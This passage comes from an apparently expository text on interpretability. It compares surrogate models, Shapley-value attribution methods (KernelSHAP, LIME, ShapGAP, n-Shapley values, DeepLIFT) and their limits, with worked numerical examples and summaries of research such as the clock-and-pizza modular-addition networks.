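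Fidelity sometimes held up on new inputs, such as Java functions nested more deeply than those in training. It also held up in a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, when longer instructions used a verb the network had seen only on its own. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time in small networks, so these results don't show how large the gaps would be for a large language model.

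SVD may fail in this way because it keeps what varies most, and the network may also rely on things that vary less. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on lists of 32 yes/no inputs to output two facts about each list, the value of one input and whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes". The networks learned to output both perfectly, including on new lists. But when one network's internal values were plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the first, easier fact. A proxy that kept just those two directions would lose most of the information about the harder one.

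### Refitting on new samples

Refitting the surrogate on new samples shows whether its structure depends on the sample. The auditor might draw 20 new samples, label them with the original model and fit a tree to each. She then checks whether the trees split on the same features, in the same order and at similar thresholds. She should also compare the trees' predictions, because trees with different structures can still give nearly the same outputs.

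In the four-row model, the mix of customers can change the tree. Suppose half of each group has a guarantor, and existing customers make up a share p of the sample. Splitting on x1 leaves a mean squared error of 1 - p, and splitting on x2 leaves 1.25p(1 - p). A greedy method therefore splits first on x2 when p is below 0.8 and on x1 when p is above 0.8. At a bank where 80% of applicants are existing customers, the first split would change from sample to sample. Some three-leaf trees would be exact, while others would have an R² of about 0.92. An auditor who fitted only one tree would not know that the other structure was possible.

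Even a structure that appears in every refit can be wrong. In the earlier example with duplicated features, the original model is f = x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. Suppose the surrogate is g = x2.

| Input (x1, x2) | In the data? | Original, f = x1 | Surrogate, g = x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | no | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 1 |

The surrogate has perfect fidelity on the data and on every subgroup of it. Refitting doesn't reveal the mismatch with the model, because each new sample contains the same duplicated columns, and software that always breaks ties the same way will choose x2 every time. The query (1,0), where the two columns differ, does reveal it. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, recommends tests of this kind, in which the proposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts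 fail.

Few real features are exact copies. If x1 records whether an applicant has an account and x2 whether the applicant has a bank card, some people probably have an account without a card. The auditor should look for real applicants like this before inventing any, because a model's output on a realistic input is more informative than its output on an impossible one.

Trained networks can also agree on all the familiar data and follow different rules on other data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. A network could get every answer right in the training data by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or just that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences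 of the same kind.

The two rules give different answers for a sequence such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not nested. On sequences like this, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first symbol. A surrogate fitted only to outputs on the familiar sequences could not distinguish these networks. Li and colleagues could often use a network's attention patterns on familiar data to predict which rule it would follow, so the networks differed internally even where their outputs matched.

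### Comparing the features that each model relies on

Finding the query (1,0) is easy with two features, but not with 50. Computing marginal Shapley values involves many such queries, so the auditor can compute these values for both models and compare them. *ShapGAP* is the average distance between the two sets of attributions over n inputs:

$$\text{ShapGAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\bigl(\phi^f(x_i),\, \phi^g(x_i)\bigr)$$

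Here φ^f(x_i) is the list of the original model's Shapley values for input x_i, φ^g(x_i) is the surrogate's, and d is a distance between the two lists, such as the ordinary (Euclidean) distance or the cosine distance. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists, so it ignores their overall magnitude.

At (1,1), the four-row model's Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. Those of the linear surrogate 0.5·x1 + 1.0·x2 are 0.25 and 0.5. Both differ by 0.25, so the Euclidean distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. The distance is the same for the other three rows, so ShapGAP is also about 0.35 for the whole table. The cosine distance is about 0.11 at (1,1) and averages 0.10 over the table.

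Fidelity already measures part of this gap. The two models have the same average output, so by completeness the differences between their attributions add up to the surrogate's error, which is 0.5 at (1,1).

ShapGAP is more useful when the two models' outputs match. In the duplicated-feature example, the marginal values at (1,1) are 0.5 and 0 for the original and 0 and 0.5 for the surrogate. The distance between these two sets of values is about 0.71, although the surrogate's fidelity on the data is perfect. Conditional values would not show the difference, because they are the same for both models. Both models should use the same baseline rows, or some of the gap may come from the choice of rows.

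In tests on random forests trained on breast cancer and German credit data, logistic regression surrogates agreed with the forests' decisions more often than decision tree surrogates did, but had much larger ShapGAPs. The paper that introduced ShapGAP concludes that logistic regression would be a misleading surrogate despite its higher fidelity. But the size of the gap may partly reflect a difference in units. The paper computes attributions for logistic regression with a fast method based on the model's coefficients, which normally explains the score before it is converted to a probability, while attributions for a forest usually explain the probability itself. Converting both to the same scale would remove this doubt.

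DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes two other comparisons. One counts how many of the top features the two models share. The other compares *counterfactuals*, which are changes to an input that would change the decision. For example, both models might reject a loan applicant, but the bank's model would approve her with one fewer missed payment, while the surrogate would approve her only with 5,000 more in income. Advice based on the surrogate would then be poor, even though the models agree on her current application.

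#### When one language model stands in for another

A similar problem arises when researchers study a language model with publicly available weights in place of a closed one they can only query. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models on yes/no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", then removed one sentence at a time to see how much the preference changed. The table gives the squared correlation for the typical pair of models, first for their preferences and then for the effects of removing sentences.

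| Questions included | Agreement on preferences | Agreement on effects of removal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Any two competent models will favour "yes" on most questions where the answer is yes and "no" on most others, which raises the correlation between their preferences. The first row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models often agree on the answer for different reasons. Within each type of question, most of the preferences' advantage in correlation disappears. The models still disagreed substantially about the effects of removing sentences. The correlation for these effects was 0.45 across all questions, while repeated runs suggested that about 0.91 was possible.

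Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the remaining cases, it did so 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether its explanation would apply to GPT-4o.

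*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) gives a more favourable result. It reports that explanations from two smaller Qwen models reached over 90% fidelity on six tasks, compared with explanations computed from GPT-4o itself. It measured fidelity differently, so the two sets of figures don't directly conflict. A claim that one model can explain another therefore needs to specify the task and the measure.

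### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using surrogates to justify decisions such as parole or medical treatment. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate must be wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that the reader can trust neither the surrogate nor the original.

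Anyone who can query the original model can do a partial check by running both models on the case in question and discarding the surrogate's explanation if their outputs differ. An applicant refused by a bank usually can't run the bank's model, so this check doesn't help her.

The auditor also doesn't need the surrogate to be right about every applicant. Suppose she draws 299 first-time applicants at random, and the surrogate comes within 10 points of the original model for all of them. She can then say with 95% confidence that it does so for at least 99% of such applicants, as long as they keep coming from the same population. Li and colleagues suggest giving AI models tolerances like those of engineering instruments, which specify the conditions where the instrument may fail. A surrogate with a stated tolerance can support a conclusion about how the bank treats first-time applicants in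 general.

Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can be useful despite occasional errors, but the reader needs to know how large the errors are and where they occur.

Her other objection is harder to answer. Even a surrogate whose outputs are almost identical to the original's may use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race is correlated with both of these, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model can therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it beyond those correlations. (COMPAS could still treat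 racial groups differently in practice without using race as an input.)

This is the duplicated-feature problem in a less exact form, and a low error rate on existing cases doesn't solve it. The direct test is to change one feature, keep the others fixed and run the original model again. Outsiders could not easily do this with COMPAS because it is proprietary. They would also have to rely on the owner for any surrogate, and an owner can choose one that makes a biased model look fair.

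Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start. She reports that a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A court that adopted such a model would not need a surrogate, but an auditor usually has to assess the model an institution already uses.

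## Where the two methods overlap

Lundberg and Lee present a set of Shapley values as a simplified model of the original one. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, deny that Shapley values approximate the original model around an input. Both claims are right because they concern different inputs. Lundberg and Lee's simplified model takes a list of which features are known and predicts the value function. This list can't specify a different income, so the simplified model can't imitate the bank's model on applicants slightly richer or poorer than the refused applicant.

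This explains why income had the same attribution in the two earlier models, even though a raise moved their outputs in opposite directions. With a single baseline person, the calculation runs each model only at that person's income and the applicant's.

### A regression that returns Shapley values

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits the simplified model by weighted least squares. It chooses the attributions that minimise

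$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to two exact constraints: φ₀ = v(∅), and φ₀ plus all the attributions equals v(N). The weight w(S) is the *Shapley kernel*. For the empty set and the full set its denominator is zero, which makes the weight infinite, and the two constraints put that infinite weight into practice.

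For the four-row model at (1,1), the constraints fix φ₀ at 0.75 and make the attributions add up to 0.25. That leaves the two single-feature sets, each with a weight of 1/2. Their values are 1 for x1 and 1.25 for x2, so the regression minimises

½(0.25 - φ₁)² + ½(0.5 - φ₂)²

With φ₂ = 0.25 - φ₁, the minimum is at φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 0.25, which are the Shapley values. The fit predicts 0.75 when only x1 is known and 1 when only x2 is known, and both predictions are 0.25 too low. Over the four feature sets, weighted equally, its R² is exactly 0, the same as a constant prediction of 1 would get.

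To see why the kernel works for any number of features, take two features i and j, and raise φᵢ slightly while lowering φⱼ by the same amount. The total stays fixed, and at the best fit this trade can't reduce the error. It only affects sets that contain one of the two features without the other. These sets come in pairs, T with i added and T with j added, where T is a set of other features. Setting the change in error to zero gives

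$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{\sum_T w\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_T w}$$

The difference between two attributions is therefore a weighted average of how much more i adds than j. The kernel works out at 1/n divided by the number of possible sets T of that size, so every size of T gets the same total weight. Averaging over random orders weights the sizes in the same way. All the differences between attributions then match those between Shapley values, and the fixed total settles the rest. (Economists got there first: Fumagalli and colleagues credit the result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and others.)

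In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of the feature sets. Each computed value of v helps estimate every feature's attribution.

#### How the weights differ from LIME's

LIME also fits a weighted linear model to lists of ones and zeros, but it gives less weight to lists with more hidden features. The next table compares the two methods' weights for an input with ten features, assuming each hidden feature multiplies LIME's weight by 1/4.

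| Features known, out of ten | Shapley kernel | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000004 |

The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so it gives a set with one known feature the same weight as a set with one missing feature. The first shows what the known feature does alone, and the second shows what the missing feature would add to all the others.

With the single baseline (0,0), KernelSHAP uses the same four outputs as the LIME fits in the earlier example, so the two methods can be compared directly. KernelSHAP assigns 0.5 to x1 and 1 to x2. It matches the model exactly at (1,1) and at (0,0), the input furthest from (1,1). LIME with a factor of 1/9 is nearly right at (1,1), but it predicts 1.12 at (0,0), where the model outputs -0.5.

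Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as heuristic and point out that they can break completeness (which they call local accuracy) or the consistency condition. This complaint is fair if the goal is to divide the gap of 1.5 between the two customers among the features. It matters much less if the goal is to know what happens near (1,1) when one feature changes, because LIME's weights come much closer to those effects.

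#### Does the regression assume additivity?

*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) treats the regression as a statistical assumption that the worth of a set of features is the sum of their separate worths plus random error. The paper is about importance over a whole dataset. One of its examples is a winner-takes-all rule, under which a set is worth as much as its best member. If two features are worth 3 and 5 alone, they are worth 5 together, and their Shapley values are 1.5 and 3.5. The proposed method looks for an increasing transformation of the worths that makes them additive, and in a case like this it aims to recover the 3 and the 5.

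Those numbers add up to 8 when there is only 5 to share, so they violate completeness. "Assumption" also seems too strong a word for additivity, because the regression returns the correct Shapley values for any value function, additive or not. When the fit is poor, the Shapley values are still correct, but they leave out much of the information in v.

### How an attribution absorbs interactions

Bordt and von Luxburg work out exactly what the summary does with the rest. They show that the usual value functions, marginal and conditional, split the original model into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the features together. Each term is what a set of features adds beyond its smaller subsets:

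$$f_S=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

At (1,1) in the four-row model, the constant is 0.75. The term for x1 is 1 - 0.75 = 0.25, and the term for x2 is 1.25 - 0.75 = 0.5. The term for the pair is 1 - 1 - 1.25 + 0.75 = -0.5. The constant and the three terms add up to 1, the model's output.

A Shapley value keeps the feature's own term and takes an equal share of every interaction the feature is part of:

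$$\phi_i=f_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}f_{ij}+\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots$$

So x1 gets 0.25 - 0.25 = 0 and x2 gets 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25.

The additive surrogate with a pair term produced these terms for the same model. The inputs in that example were independent and equally likely, so averaging over unknown features and fitting by least squares give the same decomposition.

#### When there is nothing to share

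When a model has no interactions to divide among its features, each feature's attributions follow the model's curve for that feature, as in the earlier formula for additive models. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for marginal Shapley values, even when the features are strongly correlated. To test it, they trained an additive model on the public Folktables Travel dataset, ran the standard KernelSHAP software on it and plotted the attributions for one feature. The points lay almost exactly on the model's own stepped curve for that feature. A reader would learn the same thing about such a model from an additive surrogate as from a full set of marginal attributions.

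Conditional values need independent features to recover the model's own curves and interactions. In the earlier example with f = x1 and x2 always equal to x1, the conditional value function assigns 0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2 at (1,1), and an interaction of -0.5 to cancel the surplus, although the model contains no interaction. Choosing a value function amounts to choosing how to split the model into curves and interactions, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each split corresponds to exactly one value function of this kind.

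A single list of Shapley values can't show whether features shared an interaction. The attributions 0 and 0.25 could also have come from an additive model in which x1 does nothing. Plotting one feature's attributions for many people can help reveal an interaction, because in an additive model everyone with the same value of the feature has the same marginal attribution for it. In the four-row model, x2 = 1 has an attribution of 0.75 for a new customer and 0.25 for an existing one. The average, 0.5, is x2's own term, and the difference of 0.25 in either direction is x2's half of the interaction.

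### Reporting the interactions as well

One remedy is to report some interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which give a number to every group of up to n features. When n = 1, these are ordinary Shapley values. When n equals the number of features, they are the complete decomposition, and no interaction is divided among smaller groups.

Intermediate orders need care, as in the case of the earlier model that outputs 1 only when three features are all present, with a baseline that has none of them.

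| Largest group allowed | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | - | - |
| 2 | -1/6 | 1/2 | - |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1. No feature lowers the output on its own, though the negative numbers in the second row might suggest otherwise. They only offset the values of the three pairs, which add up to more than the whole effect. Shapley-Taylor, another *interaction index* (the general name for such schemes), is easier to read when it stops at pairs, because it gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each feature. With marginal values, the schemes that Bordt and von Luxburg examine all agree once the groups are as large as the largest interaction in the model.

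The complete list is usually too long to use, since ten features form 1,023 groups. It is also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover single interactions of known size from artificial checkerboard patterns, using up to a million baseline samples. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way one, not estimate its size precisely. With too few samples, the estimates also showed effects of smaller groups that the function did not contain.

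A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which decides by a vote among the most similar past cases, had a very high degree of interaction in tests, but anyone can understand one of its decisions by looking at the cases that voted.

#### Residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of how much the single-feature numbers omit. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) sets out the geometry behind it. The four feature sets of the four-row model can be drawn as the corners of a square, where moving along an edge reveals one feature. At (1,1), x1 contributes 0.25 if it is revealed first and -0.25 if it is revealed second, and it contributes nothing on the edges that reveal x2.

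We can give each corner a running total for x1, starting from 0, and look for totals whose changes along the edges match these contributions. No totals match exactly, because one route to the corner where both features are known adds up to 0.25 and the other to -0.25. The least-squares fit gives 0.125 at each single-feature corner. Its total at the corner where both features are known is 0, which is x1's Shapley value.

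| Edge | x1's contribution | Change in the running total | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing to x1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| x2 to both | -0.25 | -0.125 | -0.125 |
| nothing to x2 | 0 | 0.125 | -0.125 |
| x1 to both | 0 | -0.125 | 0.125 |

The squared residuals sum to 0.0625, half the sum of the squared contributions. For x2 the share is a quarter. If the model ignores a feature, its contributions and residuals are all zero, so the residuals distinguish its zero from x1's. Kumar and colleagues suggest using residuals as a warning against reading too much into Shapley values. A large residual does not show which other feature is involved, so the analyst would still have to check the interaction terms.

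### Surrogates that compute attributions

KernelSHAP uses its linear surrogate only to compute the attributions. A more flexible surrogate can compute them with fewer runs of the original model. The usual choice is boosted trees, a sum of many small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees take yes/no inputs that record which features are known, and TreeSHAP can quickly compute the trees' exact Shapley values. Nobody needs to read this surrogate, so it can be as large as the data will support.

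The trees' exact Shapley values only approximate those of v. Fumagalli and colleagues note that this gap may persist even with unlimited queries, because the trees may not be able to represent v.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses linearity to correct for the trees' errors. The Shapley values of v equal those of the trees plus those of the errors, and sampling can estimate the second part. If the trees give a feature 0.30 and the errors contribute -0.05, the feature's estimated Shapley value is 0.25. The better the trees fit, the smaller the errors and the less sampling noise affects the result.

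Using the same feature sets to train the trees and to compute the correction makes the correction too small, because the trees fit those sets unusually well. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sets into ten parts, train on nine, correct on the tenth, and average over the ten ways of doing this, which gives unbiased estimates.

The method, Tree MSR, was tested on eight datasets with 40 sampled sets per feature, or 1,200 for a model with 30 features. The errors below are squared distances from the exact values, divided by the squared size of those values.

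| Estimator | Adult (×10⁻⁴) | Real Estate (×10⁻⁸) | Mean of eight datasets (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 42.6 | 2.04 | 14.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 15.7 | 2.30 | 8.8 |
| LeverageSHAP | 5.4 | 1.29 | 4.6 |
| Tree MSR | 0.17 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

Tree MSR had the lowest average error on seven of the eight datasets, and LeverageSHAP had the lowest on Real Estate. For datasets with 30 or more features, the original model was a random forest, which probably suits a tree-based surrogate. With far fewer samples, the trees have too little data to learn from, and KernelSHAP does better.

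In the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, an uncorrected proxy's error was 1.4 to 12 times as large as the corrected version's across the eight tasks.

All these estimators were accurate in absolute terms, though. KernelSHAP's mean squared error of 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ means its values were roughly 3% away from the exact ones, compared with about 1% for Tree MSR. Witter and colleagues used a single baseline input, so their errors exclude the variation between samples of baseline rows, which was far larger in the earlier German Credit example. An analyst with computing time to spare may gain more from adding baseline rows than from using a better estimator.

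#### Words in a prompt

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use boosted trees to find interactions among the words, sentences or image patches given to a model. They hide random selections of these features and record the model's output. For a model that writes text, they measure how likely it still is to produce its original answer. They fit trees to the results and convert the trees into a sum of terms, one for each group of features that matters. About 200 terms were enough in the two tasks where they checked. Shapley values and the usual interaction indices can be calculated from these terms with simple formulas.

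The method relies on a pattern in how language models respond to text. If three words interact, pairs of them usually interact too, as "not" and "good" do within "not very good". Butler and colleagues took the groups of features with the largest terms in two tasks, removed one feature from each group, and found that the smaller group also had one of the largest terms more than 80% of the time. Trees find such nested patterns easily because they add one condition at a time.

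The budget is αn log₂ n runs for n features, with α between 2 and 8. A film review of 256 words takes between 4,096 and 16,384 runs, and a passage of 64 sentences takes between 768 and 3,072. That is still a lot for one explanation, but SPEX, the group's earlier method, needed about ten times as many runs for the same fidelity.

Butler and colleagues measured fidelity as R² on 1,000 new random selections per input. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso, a sparse linear surrogate that stopped improving as the budget grew. They also cite an earlier finding that SHAP values score below zero on this test, which is worse than predicting a constant. The four-row model, with its R² of 0, shows how that can happen. Random selections hide about half the words, and the Shapley kernel gives each such selection very little weight. For predicting how a language model reacts to missing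 words, it is better to fit a surrogate for that purpose than to reuse the Shapley values.

ProxySPEX does worse when interactions aren't nested, and unfaithful trees may contain interactions the original model doesn't have. Butler and colleagues also concede that people find lists of interactions harder to follow than one number per word.

#### Contributors of training data

The players in a Shapley calculation can be something other than features. In *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026), they are the people or firms whose pictures were used to train an image generator, and v(S) is the quality of a generator trained only on the pictures from S. Computing each value of v therefore requires a new training run. A run took 129 minutes for Stable Diffusion adapted to paintings by 258 artists, so training on the study's 700 sets one after another would have taken about nine weeks.

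Lu and colleagues use two stand-ins. The first replaces the training runs. To estimate v(S), they take the generator trained on everyone's pictures and use it to generate pictures only in the styles of the artists in S. This takes 11 minutes per set, or a little over five days for all 700. The second is a boosted-tree model fitted to the 700 results, from which TreeSHAP computes each artist's value.

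The total error is at most the sum of the errors from the two steps. On artificial games with ten players, where the first step isn't needed, the trees' error after 512 queries was 0.010, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP. Ten players have only 1,024 possible sets, so both methods had queried the equivalent of half of them. The first step can be the less accurate one. For a generator of fashion pictures, its typical error was 27% of the range of v, compared with 12% from retraining with a different random seed. More queries to the stand-in can't reduce that error, and Lu and colleagues don't correct for it.

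They also tested the attributions as a surrogate. They added up the values of the contributors in each of 100 new sets, trained a generator on each set, and checked whether the totals ranked the sets correctly. The rank correlation was 0.80 for one measure of quality on a dataset of small photographs, and 0.39 for the paintings. Shapley values can therefore be used to make predictions when the only thing that varies is which players are present.

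In one application, the players were ten hospitals that had supplied skin images to train an image generator. The generated images showed a correlation of 0.21 between looking male or female and looking like melanoma. The attributions pointed to one hospital, many of whose images contained dark body hair. When Lu and colleagues retrained the generator without that hospital's images, the correlation fell almost to zero.

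## What attributions and surrogates reveal about a network's internal structure

Two neural networks can both reproduce the four-row model exactly and still calculate its scores differently. In the formulas below, ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Network A: } -0.5 + 1.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$\text{Network B: } -0.5 + 1.5x_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

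Each network has one *hidden unit*, the ReLU term, whose value is neither an input nor the output. Network A adds 2 points for any guarantor, and its hidden unit subtracts them if the applicant is already a customer. Network B's hidden unit is active only for new customers with a guarantor, so existing customers never get the 2 points.

An *intervention* is a change made to a value inside a network to find out what depends on that value. The last two columns of the table show the outputs after an intervention that sets the hidden unit to zero.

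| Input (x1, x2) | Output of both | A's unit | B's unit | A, unit set to 0 | B, unit set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | -0.5 | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

At (1,1), the intervention raises A's output to 3 and leaves B's at 1. An engineer who wanted to shrink the network by deleting the unit would need to know whether she had A or B.

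She can't learn this from Shapley values. The value function uses only the outputs for the four rows, so the exact Shapley values for A and B are the same for every input and every baseline made up of those rows. She can't learn it from a surrogate either, because both networks supply the same labels, so the fitting procedure returns the same surrogate. The three-leaf tree that splits on x1 first has perfect fidelity to both networks. At x1 = 1 it reaches a leaf without using the guarantor, but network A adds 2 points for the guarantor at that input and then subtracts them.

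A and B differ on inputs between the rows. At (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 1.25 and B outputs 0.25, so a query with fractional inputs, such as half a guarantor, can tell them apart. But that doesn't work in general. The network 1.5 - 0.5·x1 - 2·ReLU(1 - x1 - x2) gives the same output as A for every pair of numbers, so no query from outside can distinguish the two. Yet its hidden unit is active at (0,0) and inactive at (1,1), the reverse of A's, so setting it to zero at (1,1) doesn't change the output.

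### Implementation invariance

Some researchers consider this insensitivity to internal structure desirable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require an attribution method to give identical results for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, a property they call *implementation invariance*. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so the structure between them shouldn't matter. Training can also produce different internal values for the same function by chance, and the reasons given to a refused applicant shouldn't depend on which values it produced.

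Exact Shapley values satisfy the condition, and so does integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME also satisfies it, since it only runs the model. A method that satisfies the condition can't reveal anything about a network beyond its input-output function. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

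The exceptions are methods that pass numbers backwards through the network's components. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes one of them, DeepLIFT. Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's multipliers, each of which is a unit's change in output divided by its change in input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several baselines.

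Suppose the input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0). Between the baseline and the input, the input to network A's hidden unit rises from -1 to 1 and the unit's output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The attribution to x1 is 1.5 from its direct effect minus 2 × 1/2 through the unit, or 0.5. The attribution to x2 is 2 minus 1, or 1. In network B, the input to the hidden unit is 0 for both the input and the baseline, so the multiplier would be 0/0. Software then uses the slope of ReLU instead, which is usually defined as 0 at zero.

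| Attributions at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, both networks | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, network A | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, network B | 1.5 | 0 |

If the software took the slope at zero to be 1, B's values would be -0.5 and 2. All of these pairs satisfy completeness.

Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 and 1 for A and, with the same convention, 1.5 and 0 for B. This doesn't break implementation invariance, because the method uses slopes at points between the rows, where A and B are different functions. A strict test needs two networks that agree everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues provide such a pair:

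$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

Both networks output 1 at (3,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and -0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and -0.5 for the first network but 2 and -1 for the second. The second network subtracts its threshold of 1 from x1 alone, so the threshold reduces only x1's contribution. The first network subtracts the threshold after combining the features, and the multiplier at that step halves both contributions.

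Sundararajan and colleagues explain such errors by saying that the chain rule holds for slopes but not for ratios of finite changes. But their formula describes a single chain, with one value feeding the next, where the ratios do cancel correctly. Errors arise when several values feed into one unit, as they do here.

DeepLIFT's attributions depend on a network's wiring but are of little use for working out what that wiring is. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that, without implementation invariance, attributions may carry information about the architecture. But an analyst who sees attributions of 1.5 and 0 can't infer network B from them, because a network that ignored x2 could produce the same pair.

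Attributions can still help an engineer find a flaw in a network's design. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. That seemed wrong for a network meant to take an atom's neighbours into account. They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, which explained the identical attributions.

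### The clock and the pizza

Networks A and B are artificial, but ordinary training produces similar cases. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The networks learned to get every answer right, but they did not all use the same algorithm.

Both main algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Networks store positions as coordinates, so adding angles requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's. A transformer's attention mechanism can do this multiplication.

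The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 12 and 1, which have the same sum, it is also at 15 degrees but almost at the edge. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Doubling the line's angle gives 30 degrees. This needs absolute values rather than multiplication, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

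The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on a clock, because their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't determine a line. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

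The weakness shows up in the networks' scores. A network gives a score to each candidate answer c and picks the highest. For one circle, with w setting the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr) \qquad \text{pizza: } \bigl|\cos\bigl(w(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the score depend on the difference between a and b, but it doesn't change which answer has the highest score unless the distance is zero.

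#### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a typical pizza network, trained with constant attention, with a typical clock network, trained with ordinary attention. Their first measure, *gradient symmetricity*, is how similarly the score responds to small changes in a's internal coordinates and in b's. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two sets of coordinates, so the two responses should be identical. Their average cosine similarity was 99.37% in the pizza network and 33.36% in the clock network.

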